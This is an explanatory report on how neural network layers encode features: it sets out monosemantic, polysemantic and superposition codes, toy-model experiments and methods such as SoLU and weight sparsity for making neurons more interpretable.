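# Monosemantic, polysemantic and superposition codes in neural network layers

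## What a code in a neural network layer is, and the three schemes

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer make up a vector. In a plain feedforward network, where every layer receives input only from the layer before it, information about the input can reach the output only through that vector. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls the layer a bottleneck for this reason. If such a network can tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, the pattern of activations in every layer must differ in some way between the two. The layer's code is the rule that links patterns of activation to properties of the input.

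Many such rules are possible. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two. A local representation, the simplest rule, uses one computing element for each thing the network has to represent. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many things. Current terminology divides codes a little more finely, into monosemantic, polysemantic and superposition codes. The choice of code matters most for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its parts, because it determines whether anyone can understand a layer one neuron at a time.

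### Features, directions and decoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle, a floppy ear or a mention of a particular famous person. There is no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron. In *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Chan (2024) reports knowing of no good definition in the literature. Examples are enough for most purposes, but the lack of an agreed definition matters when classifying codes.

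Suppose a layer has m neurons and represents d features. Each feature has a value on a given input, f₁ for the first, f₂ for the second and so on, which is zero when the feature is absent. The standard model of a layer, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes the activation vector h a weighted sum:

h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is a feature direction, the vector of activations that a feature adds to the layer when it is present at strength 1. These directions are the columns of the matrix W. For example, a layer of two neurons might have two features with directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). An input with the first feature at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.5 then produces the activations (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4).

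The idea that layers work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It requires only the step from feature values to activations to be linear. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum of pixels detects a dog.

A decoder is any procedure that recovers feature values from activations. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by the entries of the feature's own direction and adds up the results. For the first feature in the example, this gives 1.3, when the true value is 1. The extra 0.3 is interference from the second feature, whose direction overlaps with that of the first. A better decoder divides the second activation by 0.8 to get 0.5, the correct value of the second feature, and then subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 from the first activation to get exactly 1. Both procedures are linear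 decoders, since they use only weighted sums, so overlap between two directions doesn't by itself destroy information. Once features outnumber neurons, however, no linear decoder can undo the overlaps for every combination of feature values.

The usual score for a decoder is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. R² is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the feature's average. A feature is recoverable if some decoder has an R² within a chosen tolerance of 1.

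Overlapping directions interfere mainly when their features appear in the same input, which is rare when features are sparse. Most features are sparse, meaning that they are absent from most inputs. Most photographs, for example, contain no dog's head. Elhage and colleagues write S for the probability that a feature is absent. At S = 0.99, a feature appears in one input out of a hundred, and two independent features appear together in one out of ten thousand.

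Geometrically, each neuron is an axis in the space of activation vectors, at right angles to all the others. In some layers these axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. If we apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the network behaves exactly as before, although every axis now means something else. Other layers apply a nonlinear function to each activation separately, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result then depends on where the axes lie. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and they reserve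 the word "neuron" for its axes, because it only makes sense to ask whether a single axis is interpretable when the basis is privileged.

### Three schemes and a terse caption

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) distinguish three codes by how inputs match up with neuron activations. They classify the code of a whole layer, whereas researchers had mostly asked whether a single neuron responds to one thing or several. In a monosemantic code, the match is one-to-one without overlap, so each input has its own neurons, which no other input uses. In a polysemantic code, the match is one-to-one with overlap, so each input still has its own activation pattern, but the patterns share neurons. In a superposition code, which Marshall and Kirchner consider a sub-type of polysemantic code, the match is one-to-many.

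All of this comes from a figure caption that is too terse to settle a hard case. Marshall and Kirchner can't mean "one-to-many" literally when they apply it to superposition. Taken literally, it describes a redundant code, in which many activation patterns can stand for one input and a slightly damaged pattern still decodes correctly. They do write elsewhere that they expect a network under noise to become more redundant by spreading its inputs over "multiple activation patterns". But they treat superposition throughout as the dense code with no redundancy, and they recommend it for any network that has more features to encode than neurons per layer. In their illustration of dropout, a training technique that sets a random fraction of a layer's activations to zero, the polysemantic code recovers and the superposition code loses information. The literal wording also conflicts with the remark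 about sub-types, since a one-to-many match is not a special case of a one-to-one match. That remark makes sense only if overlap defines polysemantic coding and superposition is overlap under crowded conditions.

Counting features is safer than interpreting the caption, so this report calls a code superposition when it holds more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions, which for these layers means more than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues use the word in the same sense. Shi and colleagues measure this with the packing degree, the number of recoverable features divided by the number of dimensions, which exceeds 1 in a superposition code. A polysemantic code is any code in which features share neurons, whether or not they outnumber the neurons, so superposition is a sub-type of it. Usage elsewhere varies. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues,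 2026) requires only that each feature's direction overlap with another's and that a decoder recover them all. Shi and colleagues point out that a set of features no larger than the number of neurons can meet this definition.

### Coloured shapes in sixteen, eight and four neurons

In 1989 Thorpe compared several ways a group of neurons might represent shapes of different colours, as examples of local and distributed coding in neuroscience. Olah (2023) revisited them in *Distributed Representations* with superposition in mind. With four colours (red, green, blue, black) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star), there are sixteen possible objects. Each neuron is either on or off. When several objects are in view, a neuron is on if any one of them would switch it on.

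Each code determines which sets of objects the layer can represent at once, for instance a red circle beside a blue square. It also determines which groups of objects a linear readout can select when objects are presented one at a time. A linear readout is a neuron in the next layer that fires when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. Sixteen objects form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 groups, including the empty group and the full one.

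The local code has one neuron for each of the sixteen objects. It can represent any set of objects, since each object in view activates only its own neuron. A linear readout can also select any group, by giving weight 1 to the neurons for its members and weight 0 to the rest. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles, which no other code in the comparison allows. The local code can mislead researchers who use linear probes, which are decoders trained to detect a property the researcher has named in advance. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though the layer has no feature "red" in any useful sense, because it represents all sixteen objects as unrelated.

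Thorpe's "semi-local" code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and any object switches on two of them. The code can identify a single object, but a red circle and a blue square together switch on the same four neurons as a red square and a blue circle. Bau traces this problem to the connectionist researchers of the 1980s, who met it when they tried to store two points using one group of neurons for x and another for y, because nothing in the pattern shows which x belongs to which y. The colour-plus-shape code can represent a set of objects unambiguously only if they all share a colour or all share a shape.

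Its linear readouts have a matching weakness. They can select red things, squares, or only red squares (weight 1 on each of the two neurons, threshold 1.5), but they can't select black circles and red triangles without also selecting black triangles or red circles. To select the first two, the weights for black plus circle and for red plus triangle must each exceed the threshold, so the four weights must sum to more than twice the threshold. To leave out the other two, black plus triangle and red plus circle must each fall below the threshold, which is impossible because the same four weights would then sum to less than twice the threshold. A linear readout is unable to select a group exactly when the group contains two objects that would both fall outside it if they swapped shapes.

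The dense code needs four neurons, because four on-off units have sixteen patterns, one for each object. It can represent only one object at a time. If one object has the pattern 0011 and another 0101, the two together produce 0111, which is already a third object's pattern. Olah notes that a linear probe can't in general select most colours or shapes, let alone arbitrary groups. If the patterns are assigned at random, a linear probe can separate the four red objects from the other twelve in 88 of 1,820 cases, or about 5% of the time. If instead the first two neurons encode colour and the last two encode shape, a probe can select any single colour, but it can't select some pairs of colours, such as those numbered 01 and 10.

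| Code | Neurons | Neurons on for one object | Sets it can represent without ambiguity | Groups a linear readout can select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| Colour plus shape | 8 | 2 | 105 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 16, all single objects | 1,882 |

### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the two smaller codes in the table save neurons by two unrelated methods. This differs from the traditional view of Thorpe's examples, in which they form a single scale, from local codes at the top of the table to increasingly distributed ones at the bottom.

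The colour-plus-shape code saves neurons by composition. Its features are eight properties instead of sixteen objects, and it represents each object as a combination of two properties. Each neuron still stands for a single property. The dense code uses the sixteen objects as its features and packs them into four neurons by superposition, so no neuron stands for anything in particular.

The two methods compete because the patterns a layer uses for combinations of features can't be used to store more features. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can be no larger than m. If the features never occur together, each one needs only one pattern, and the layer can store 2ᵐ of them. Four neurons can thus store four features that combine freely or sixteen that never occur together. Reading out features packed this tightly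 takes a nonlinear step.

Composition and superposition give distributed representations two different benefits, which are often credited to them together. Composition helps a network generalise. If the same neuron signals red for every object, a later layer that has learned how to handle red things can apply this to a red star, even if no red star appeared in training. Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. More composition tends to mean less superposition.

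Mixtures are possible too, and are probably the interesting case. Thorpe's remaining example, the "semi-distributed" code, represents colours and shapes separately but spreads each property over several neurons, so that neurons A and B together mean green while D and E together mean square. A single neuron responds to a few different properties. The scheme works because no object has two colours at once, so the patterns that would have meant "red and green" are free for other uses. Sparse features free up many more patterns in a similar way. If only a fixed number of features can be active at once, the number that a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, a result that Olah takes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

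Olah presents this as an informal note and acknowledges that it may contain mistakes. The counting argument is hard to dispute for on-off neurons, but real activations are graded, so it needs an extra assumption. A neuron with unlimited precision could in principle carry any number of distinct messages, so, as Shi and colleagues observe, a layer's width doesn't limit the number of messages until we specify how finely a decoder can distinguish activations.

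### Three questions for any code

Given a layer and a list of its features, three questions settle which kind of code it has.

1. Does each neuron respond to only one feature?
2. Are the feature directions orthogonal, that is, at right angles to one another?
3. Are there more recoverable features than dimensions?

A code with a neuron for each feature has orthogonal directions, but a code can also have orthogonal directions when its neurons each respond to several features. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a layer of two neurons. When the features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each feature has a neuron to itself. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, and anyone who examined them singly would call them polysemantic. But the directions are still orthogonal (their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5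 = 0), and a linear decoder that rotates the activations back recovers both features exactly. Thorpe's codes can't include this case because on-off neurons can't express a rotation.

The answers also constrain one another in other ways. If no two features share a neuron, their directions have no nonzero entry in common, so they are orthogonal. If features outnumber dimensions, some directions must overlap, because a space of m dimensions has room for only m at right angles, and some neuron must serve more than one feature, as Chan points out. That leaves four possible combinations of answers. In a monosemantic code, no two features share a neuron, their directions are orthogonal, and they don't outnumber the dimensions. The rotated code differs only in that features share neurons. The pair of directions used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), also share a neuron, and they overlap even though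 the layer has room for both at right angles, but a linear decoder can still separate them. In a superposition code, features outnumber dimensions, so they share neurons and some of their directions overlap. The last three codes are all polysemantic, so finding that a network's neurons each respond to several things, which is usually what researchers observe first, doesn't show which of the three the network uses.

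The number of recoverable features in a layer depends on which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues describe a single neuron that holds two sparse features, one that raises its activation and one that lowers it. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare enough, but no linear decoder can explain more than half the variance of either. The neuron therefore has two recoverable features if ReLU decoders are allowed, and none if decoders must be linear.

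All three answers also depend on the list of features, which is a problem because "feature" lacks a definition. With colours and shapes on the list, the eight-neuron code is monosemantic. If the list instead contains the sixteen objects, each neuron responds to four of them, and the red circle and the red square overlap in the neuron for red. A decoder given one object at a time can then tell sixteen features apart in eight dimensions, so the same layer is a superposition code. The choice between the lists is easy in this example but may not be in a trained network. A comment under Chan's post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction responds both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic.

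## Monosemantic codes, with one neuron for each feature

Once researchers have fixed a list of features, a monosemantic code is easy to follow from input to output. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's activations by its incoming weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. In a monosemantic code, the incoming weights and bias make the neuron's activation positive only when one particular feature is present, and the size of the activation gives the feature's strength. The next layer receives this activation multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weights, so the feature's whole effect passes through these weights.

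*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that appears to represent a single feature in a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models). The neuron fires on text in base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Because the model has only one layer, the neuron's outgoing weights act directly on the model's predictions. They raise the probability of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lower the probability of fragments of English words, so the model is more likely to predict that base64 text will be followed by more base64 text.

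If an experimenter sets a neuron in a monosemantic code to zero, the next layer receives the same input as it would if that neuron's feature were absent, with all other features unchanged. If two neurons respond to the same feature, the experimenter has to set both to zero.

### The limit of m features

In the equation h = Wf, each row of W corresponds to a neuron and each column to a feature. A monosemantic code allows at most one nonzero entry in each row. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different feature, with weights 2, 1 and 0.5, and their activations are 3, 0 and 0.2. Dividing each activation by its weight gives feature values of 1.5, 0 and 0.4. A decoder for one feature therefore needs only one weight on one neuron, and no other feature can interfere. Since each feature needs at least one neuron of its own, m neurons can represent at most m features.

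A monosemantic code needs a neuron for each feature, however rare the feature is, so a network that has to store many rare facts would need many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). A neuron for one such person would almost always have an activation of zero.

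Some computations lower the limit further. A ReLU layer needs two neurons to compute the absolute value of a feature that can be positive or negative, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six neurons to compute the absolute values of three features, it learned to use one neuron for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side.

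### Why a nonlinearity favours alignment

Nothing so far explains why features should line up with neurons, because a linear decoder can also recover the features perfectly from the rotated code with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The aligned and rotated codes behave differently when a ReLU acts on each neuron.

In the rotated code, an input with only the second feature, at strength 1, gives (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0.71). An input with both features at strength 0.5 also gives (0, 0.71), so the next layer receives the same values for both inputs. In the aligned code, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same inputs give (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

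This encourages alignment but does not guarantee it. A large positive bias on every neuron keeps all the activations above zero, where the ReLU has no effect, and the rotated code then works as well as the aligned one. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons in one of their toy models a bias, they found that training kept the activations above zero in this way.

A transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis because they apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues explain that the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to, has no privileged basis. As with word embeddings, rotating it leaves the model's outputs unchanged if the surrounding weights undo the rotation. A code with one feature per coordinate therefore performs no better than one that spreads every feature over all the coordinates, so there is no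 reason to expect the residual stream to have one feature per coordinate.

### When training produces a monosemantic code

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity with a network that has to pass ten features through five neurons and then reproduce them:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the ten feature values and x′ the network's reconstruction. Each feature that is present takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features decrease in importance, so an error on each one counts 25% less than an error on the one before. Because networks this small are hard to optimise, the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss (the weighted error that training minimises).

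When features were present about half the time or more, all five neurons were monosemantic. Five neurons can represent only five of the ten features this way, so the network left out the rest. As features became rarer, some began to share neurons, and when they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, only the three most important still had their own. The number of monosemantic neurons fell to two at 15%, one at 12% and none at 8% or below, as the network represented more features in superposition.

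Storing one more feature helps whenever that feature is present, which is on a fraction p of inputs. The interference is worst when two overlapping features are present together, which is on a fraction p² of inputs. The harm therefore shrinks faster than the benefit as features become rarer.

The hidden ReLU in this toy model does nothing useful for the task and only limits how the network can encode the features, a weakness its designers acknowledge. The absolute-value task avoids this problem because the network needs the ReLU to solve it. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the result was similar. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, and neurons began to represent more than one when features became sparse enough. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

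Both experiments had fewer neurons than features. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied networks with more neurons than features. They compressed 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, into 64 numbers by a fixed random projection, and trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if its response to one feature made up more than 99.9% of the sum of its responses to all 512 features.

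Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the steps that training takes) reached the same loss with very different codes. Some codes were mostly polysemantic, but at the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. A network's performance therefore doesn't reveal its code, which can depend on incidental details of training.

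The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which probably help the ReLU remove weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, so low that no neuron fired, and let a slight pull towards zero raise them until training could begin. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried and had a slightly lower loss, but about 64 highly polysemantic neurons remained, roughly one for each input number. Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but increased the computation needed to run them. Simple attempts to reduce that computation by making the networks sparse raised the loss substantially.

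Monosemantic neurons can also appear without steering. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on data that fell into 25 clusters, where the correct output depended on a different direction of the input in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels. With ReLU neurons, about 16% of the active neurons had incoming weights that aligned with a single cluster, and about two-thirds of these got more than half of their activation energy (mean squared activation) from that cluster. With ReGLU neurons, which pass one weighted sum through a ReLU and multiply the result by another weighted sum, the figures were 44% and 96%. Half is a much more lenient threshold than 99.9%, but a neuron that fired equally on all clusters would get only 4% of its energy from each.

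Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, as the number of clusters grows, such networks can learn from far fewer examples than methods that seek a single low-dimensional description of all the data. But the proof doesn't compare these networks with polysemantic ones, so it doesn't show that monosemantic neurons are better for performance.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, cites conflicting results on that question. Wang and colleagues improved performance by reducing monosemanticity, while Yan and colleagues found that monosemanticity and a model's capacity rose together. The toy experiments suggest that the answer depends on whether the network has enough neurons for its features. A network with too few has to give up some features to stay monosemantic, and when those features are sparse, it could have kept more of them by having them share neurons.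 It may lose nothing by staying monosemantic if it has more neurons than it needs.

### Attempts to engineer monosemantic neurons

In the toy models, penalizing the total activation of the hidden layer is enough to remove superposition, but it raises the loss. Making neurons monosemantic is harder in language models. Attempts to do so started from the view that most neurons in ordinary transformers are uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since challenged that view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

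The best-known early attempt was the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces the usual activation function of an MLP layer with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's inputs into positive fractions that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. When each input is multiplied by its fraction, large inputs suppress small ones. A feature that puts 4 on one neuron and 0 on three others keeps about 95% of its size, while a feature of the same length that puts 2 on each of the four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

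SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, removed this penalty. Some of the researchers then spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading text on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters.

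The LayerNorm may have restored performance by allowing superposition again. When SoLU shrinks a feature that many neurons share, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the idea that SoLU makes some features easier to find while hiding others. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because a neuron's strongest activations can all have one meaning while its weaker ones have several.

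Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, take the SoLU result as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of a single operation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it hard to spread a feature over many coordinates. Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, since a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

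The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. In the circuit that closes quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Some units in this circuit were exactly monosemantic over the full range of training data, but others weren't. In more complex tasks, features were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

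Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models.

Mixture-of-experts models can provide more neurons with less computation, because they divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and run only a few blocks on each token. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition, because a neuron for a rare feature takes little computation if it seldom runs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) supports the prediction with probing experiments in which expert neurons were significantly less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary models. However, the architecture doesn't guarantee one feature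 per neuron.

A constraint can organise a network without making its neurons monosemantic. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, placed the units of an image classifier on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. The average monosemanticity score, which is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class of image, barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236. The score may be too coarse to rule out an improvement, since a neuron that responds only to a certain texture would score low if the texture appears in many classes.

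Another option is to train the model as usual and split its neurons afterwards. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and groups them by which neurons in the previous layer were responsible. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one for each group. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their outputs add up to the original neuron's input to its activation function, and the model performs exactly as before. The subunits are more monosemantic than the neurons they replace, but there are more of them to examine. The rest of the network still receives only their sum, so the code that the model uses remains polysemantic.

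## Polysemantic codes, in which features share neurons without having to

Some of the networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained learned mostly polysemantic codes, although they had twice as many neurons as features. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the only reason features share them. Features also share neurons in the rotated code, but a nonlinearity on each neuron works against that code. Features can also share a neuron because random starting weights put them there, because the network spreads each feature over a set of neurons that overlaps with other sets, or because the features are related and the network treats them alike.

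### Incidental polysemanticity

Training starts from random weights, so some neurons respond slightly to a useful feature, and training amplifies these responses. If something also favours sparse activations, one neuron tends to end up representing the whole feature, usually the one that responded most at the start. But the same neuron may start with the strongest response to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and it may then end up representing both. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity, because the network could have reached a low loss without it.

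A preliminary report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a model simple enough to follow step by step. The network has d features and at least as many neurons (m ≥ d), and it tries to reproduce its input:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh)

The network has no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the activations h are the direction of that feature. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute activations.

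When feature i is present, the output for feature j is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the feature directions. Ignoring the penalty, the network is therefore perfect if every direction has length 1 and no two directions have a positive inner product. A monosemantic code meets both conditions. So does a code in which one feature raises a neuron's activation to 1 and another lowers it to −1. The inner product of their directions is −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero.

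Early in training, directions barely interfere with one another, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two other influences then decide what happens to each weight in a feature's direction. The reconstruction error makes the weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate:

change in the weight's size = (1 − ‖w‖²) × size − λ

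Here ‖w‖ is the length of the feature's direction. Weights larger than λ / (1 − ‖w‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a direction has two weights left, 0.8 and 0.45. The squared length is about 0.84, so the first term is 0.13 for the larger weight and 0.07 for the smaller one. After subtracting 0.1, the larger weight grows at a rate of about 0.03 and the smaller one shrinks at about the same rate. As the length approaches 1, the threshold rises and removes larger and larger weights, until the feature has only one neuron. This takes roughly 1/λ of training time.

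Interference matters again when two features settle on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, the presence of either feature makes the output for the other positive. This error shrinks both weights until at least one reaches zero and its feature has to use another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the interference is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero, so no error causes the features to separate.

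Two given features have the same best starting neuron with probability 1/m. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, and the signs are opposite in half of the collisions, so about d²/4m neurons should end up with two features. With 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The layer would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one.

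Each shared neuron represents two features in one dimension, but the layer as a whole isn't in superposition, because other neurons represent no features. In the 256-neuron layer, a perfect code with 64 shared neurons would leave another 64 unused.

Features can share neurons unusually easily in this model, partly because they never appear together. If two features on the same neuron did, their contributions would cancel and the network would miss both. In a comment under the report, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred independently and coincided often enough. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that someone should test the effect. The hidden neurons also have no nonlinearity, so unlike ReLU neurons, they can use negative activations for a second feature. Two features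 on a ReLU neuron would have to be distinguished some other way, and the report suggests that context could do this if the features never occur in the same setting.

The report also acknowledges that penalties on activations are uncommon in practice. Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another possible cause, so the mechanism may not depend on a penalty. (Noise can also make it useful to spread a feature over several neurons as protection, which is a separate reason for sharing.)

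### Feature-channel coding

In incidental polysemanticity, each feature ends up on a single neuron. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes networks that use feature-channel coding, in which each feature occupies a set of neurons, called its code, and the codes of different features overlap.

The idea comes from a hand-built network for logical operations. Suppose a layer has to detect when two inputs, x₃ and x₆, are both 1. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. In feature-channel coding, several neurons, say numbers 4 and 10, perform this calculation. Other pairs of inputs use other sets of neurons, and a neuron may belong to more than one set. A false signal on one shared neuron has little effect because the next layer adds up the whole set.

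Adler and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find such a scheme. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output neuron on formulas made of eight clauses. Each clause joins two inputs by AND, each input appears in exactly one clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. The training set had 30,000 random inputs, half of them true instances, with between two and six of the 16 variables switched on.

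In one typical network, three of the eight clauses had these codes:

| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

All three codes include neuron 6. Neuron 4 belongs to four of the eight codes, so its activation alone isn't enough to tell which clause is true, or even whether any is. If only x₃ and x₄ are on, the formula is false because these inputs belong to different clauses, but neuron 4 has positive weights from both and still fires.

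The network still gets the answer right for two reasons. First, inputs x₃ and x₄ share only two code neurons, 0 and 4, while x₃ and x₁₁ share six, so the false signal is much weaker than a true one. Second, x₃ and x₄ both excite neuron 3, which counteracts the false signal through its negative weight to the output. Inputs x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite effects on neuron 3 that largely cancel, so it hardly lowers the output when the clause is true.

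Adler and colleagues found all this by examining the weights, without recording any activations. They separated the neurons by the sign of their weight to the output. Among neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs of each clause had almost identical incoming weights. The clause's code consisted of the neurons where these incoming weights were positive, and those neurons had clearly negative biases, as the AND calculation requires. Among neurons with negative output weights, the incoming weights from a clause's two inputs tended to have opposite signs, as on neuron 3.

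This let Adler and colleagues recover the formula without knowing it in advance. For each input, they took the absolute values of its weights to all the neurons and looked for the other input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with these. Taking absolute values helps because two inputs in the same clause have similar weights on some neurons and opposite weights on others. The method recovered nearly every pair whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, in tests on networks of several sizes with ten random formulas per setting. It would be harder to use on a language model, where nobody knows beforehand that the network computes ANDs of pairs of inputs. Adler and colleagues describe their extension to deeper networks as preliminary.

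The clauses didn't need to share neurons. Eight neurons could each have detected one clause, with a ninth supplying a constant negative signal. The ninth would be needed because the output neuron has no bias, and its output must be low when no clause is true. Seven neurons would still have been unused. In the trained network, neuron 2 is barely used, yet the clauses share the other neurons.

In further experiments, codes overlapped even though the layers had even more spare neurons. In one, a layer of 16 neurons was trained to detect only two clauses of four variables each. Neurons 1, 3, 4 and 6 coded for one clause, and neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 coded for the other. The second clause had smaller weights on the two shared neurons and relied mainly on neurons 2 and 5, so training had reduced the overlap without removing it.

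With four clauses and 64 neurons, each clause had about 14 code neurons, compared with about two if the signs had been random. Only about half of the neurons had positive weights to the output. The four codes, with about 56 code neurons in total, therefore had to share roughly 32 neurons, so some neurons belonged to more than one code.

Another network had to find four consecutive ones in a string of 128 bits, using 128 neurons. The run can start in 125 places, so each place could have had its own neuron. But the codes for these places together used only 70 neurons, with an average of nearly 13 neurons per code. Two codes shared an average of 2.35 neurons, about as many as two random sets of that size drawn from the 70 would share.

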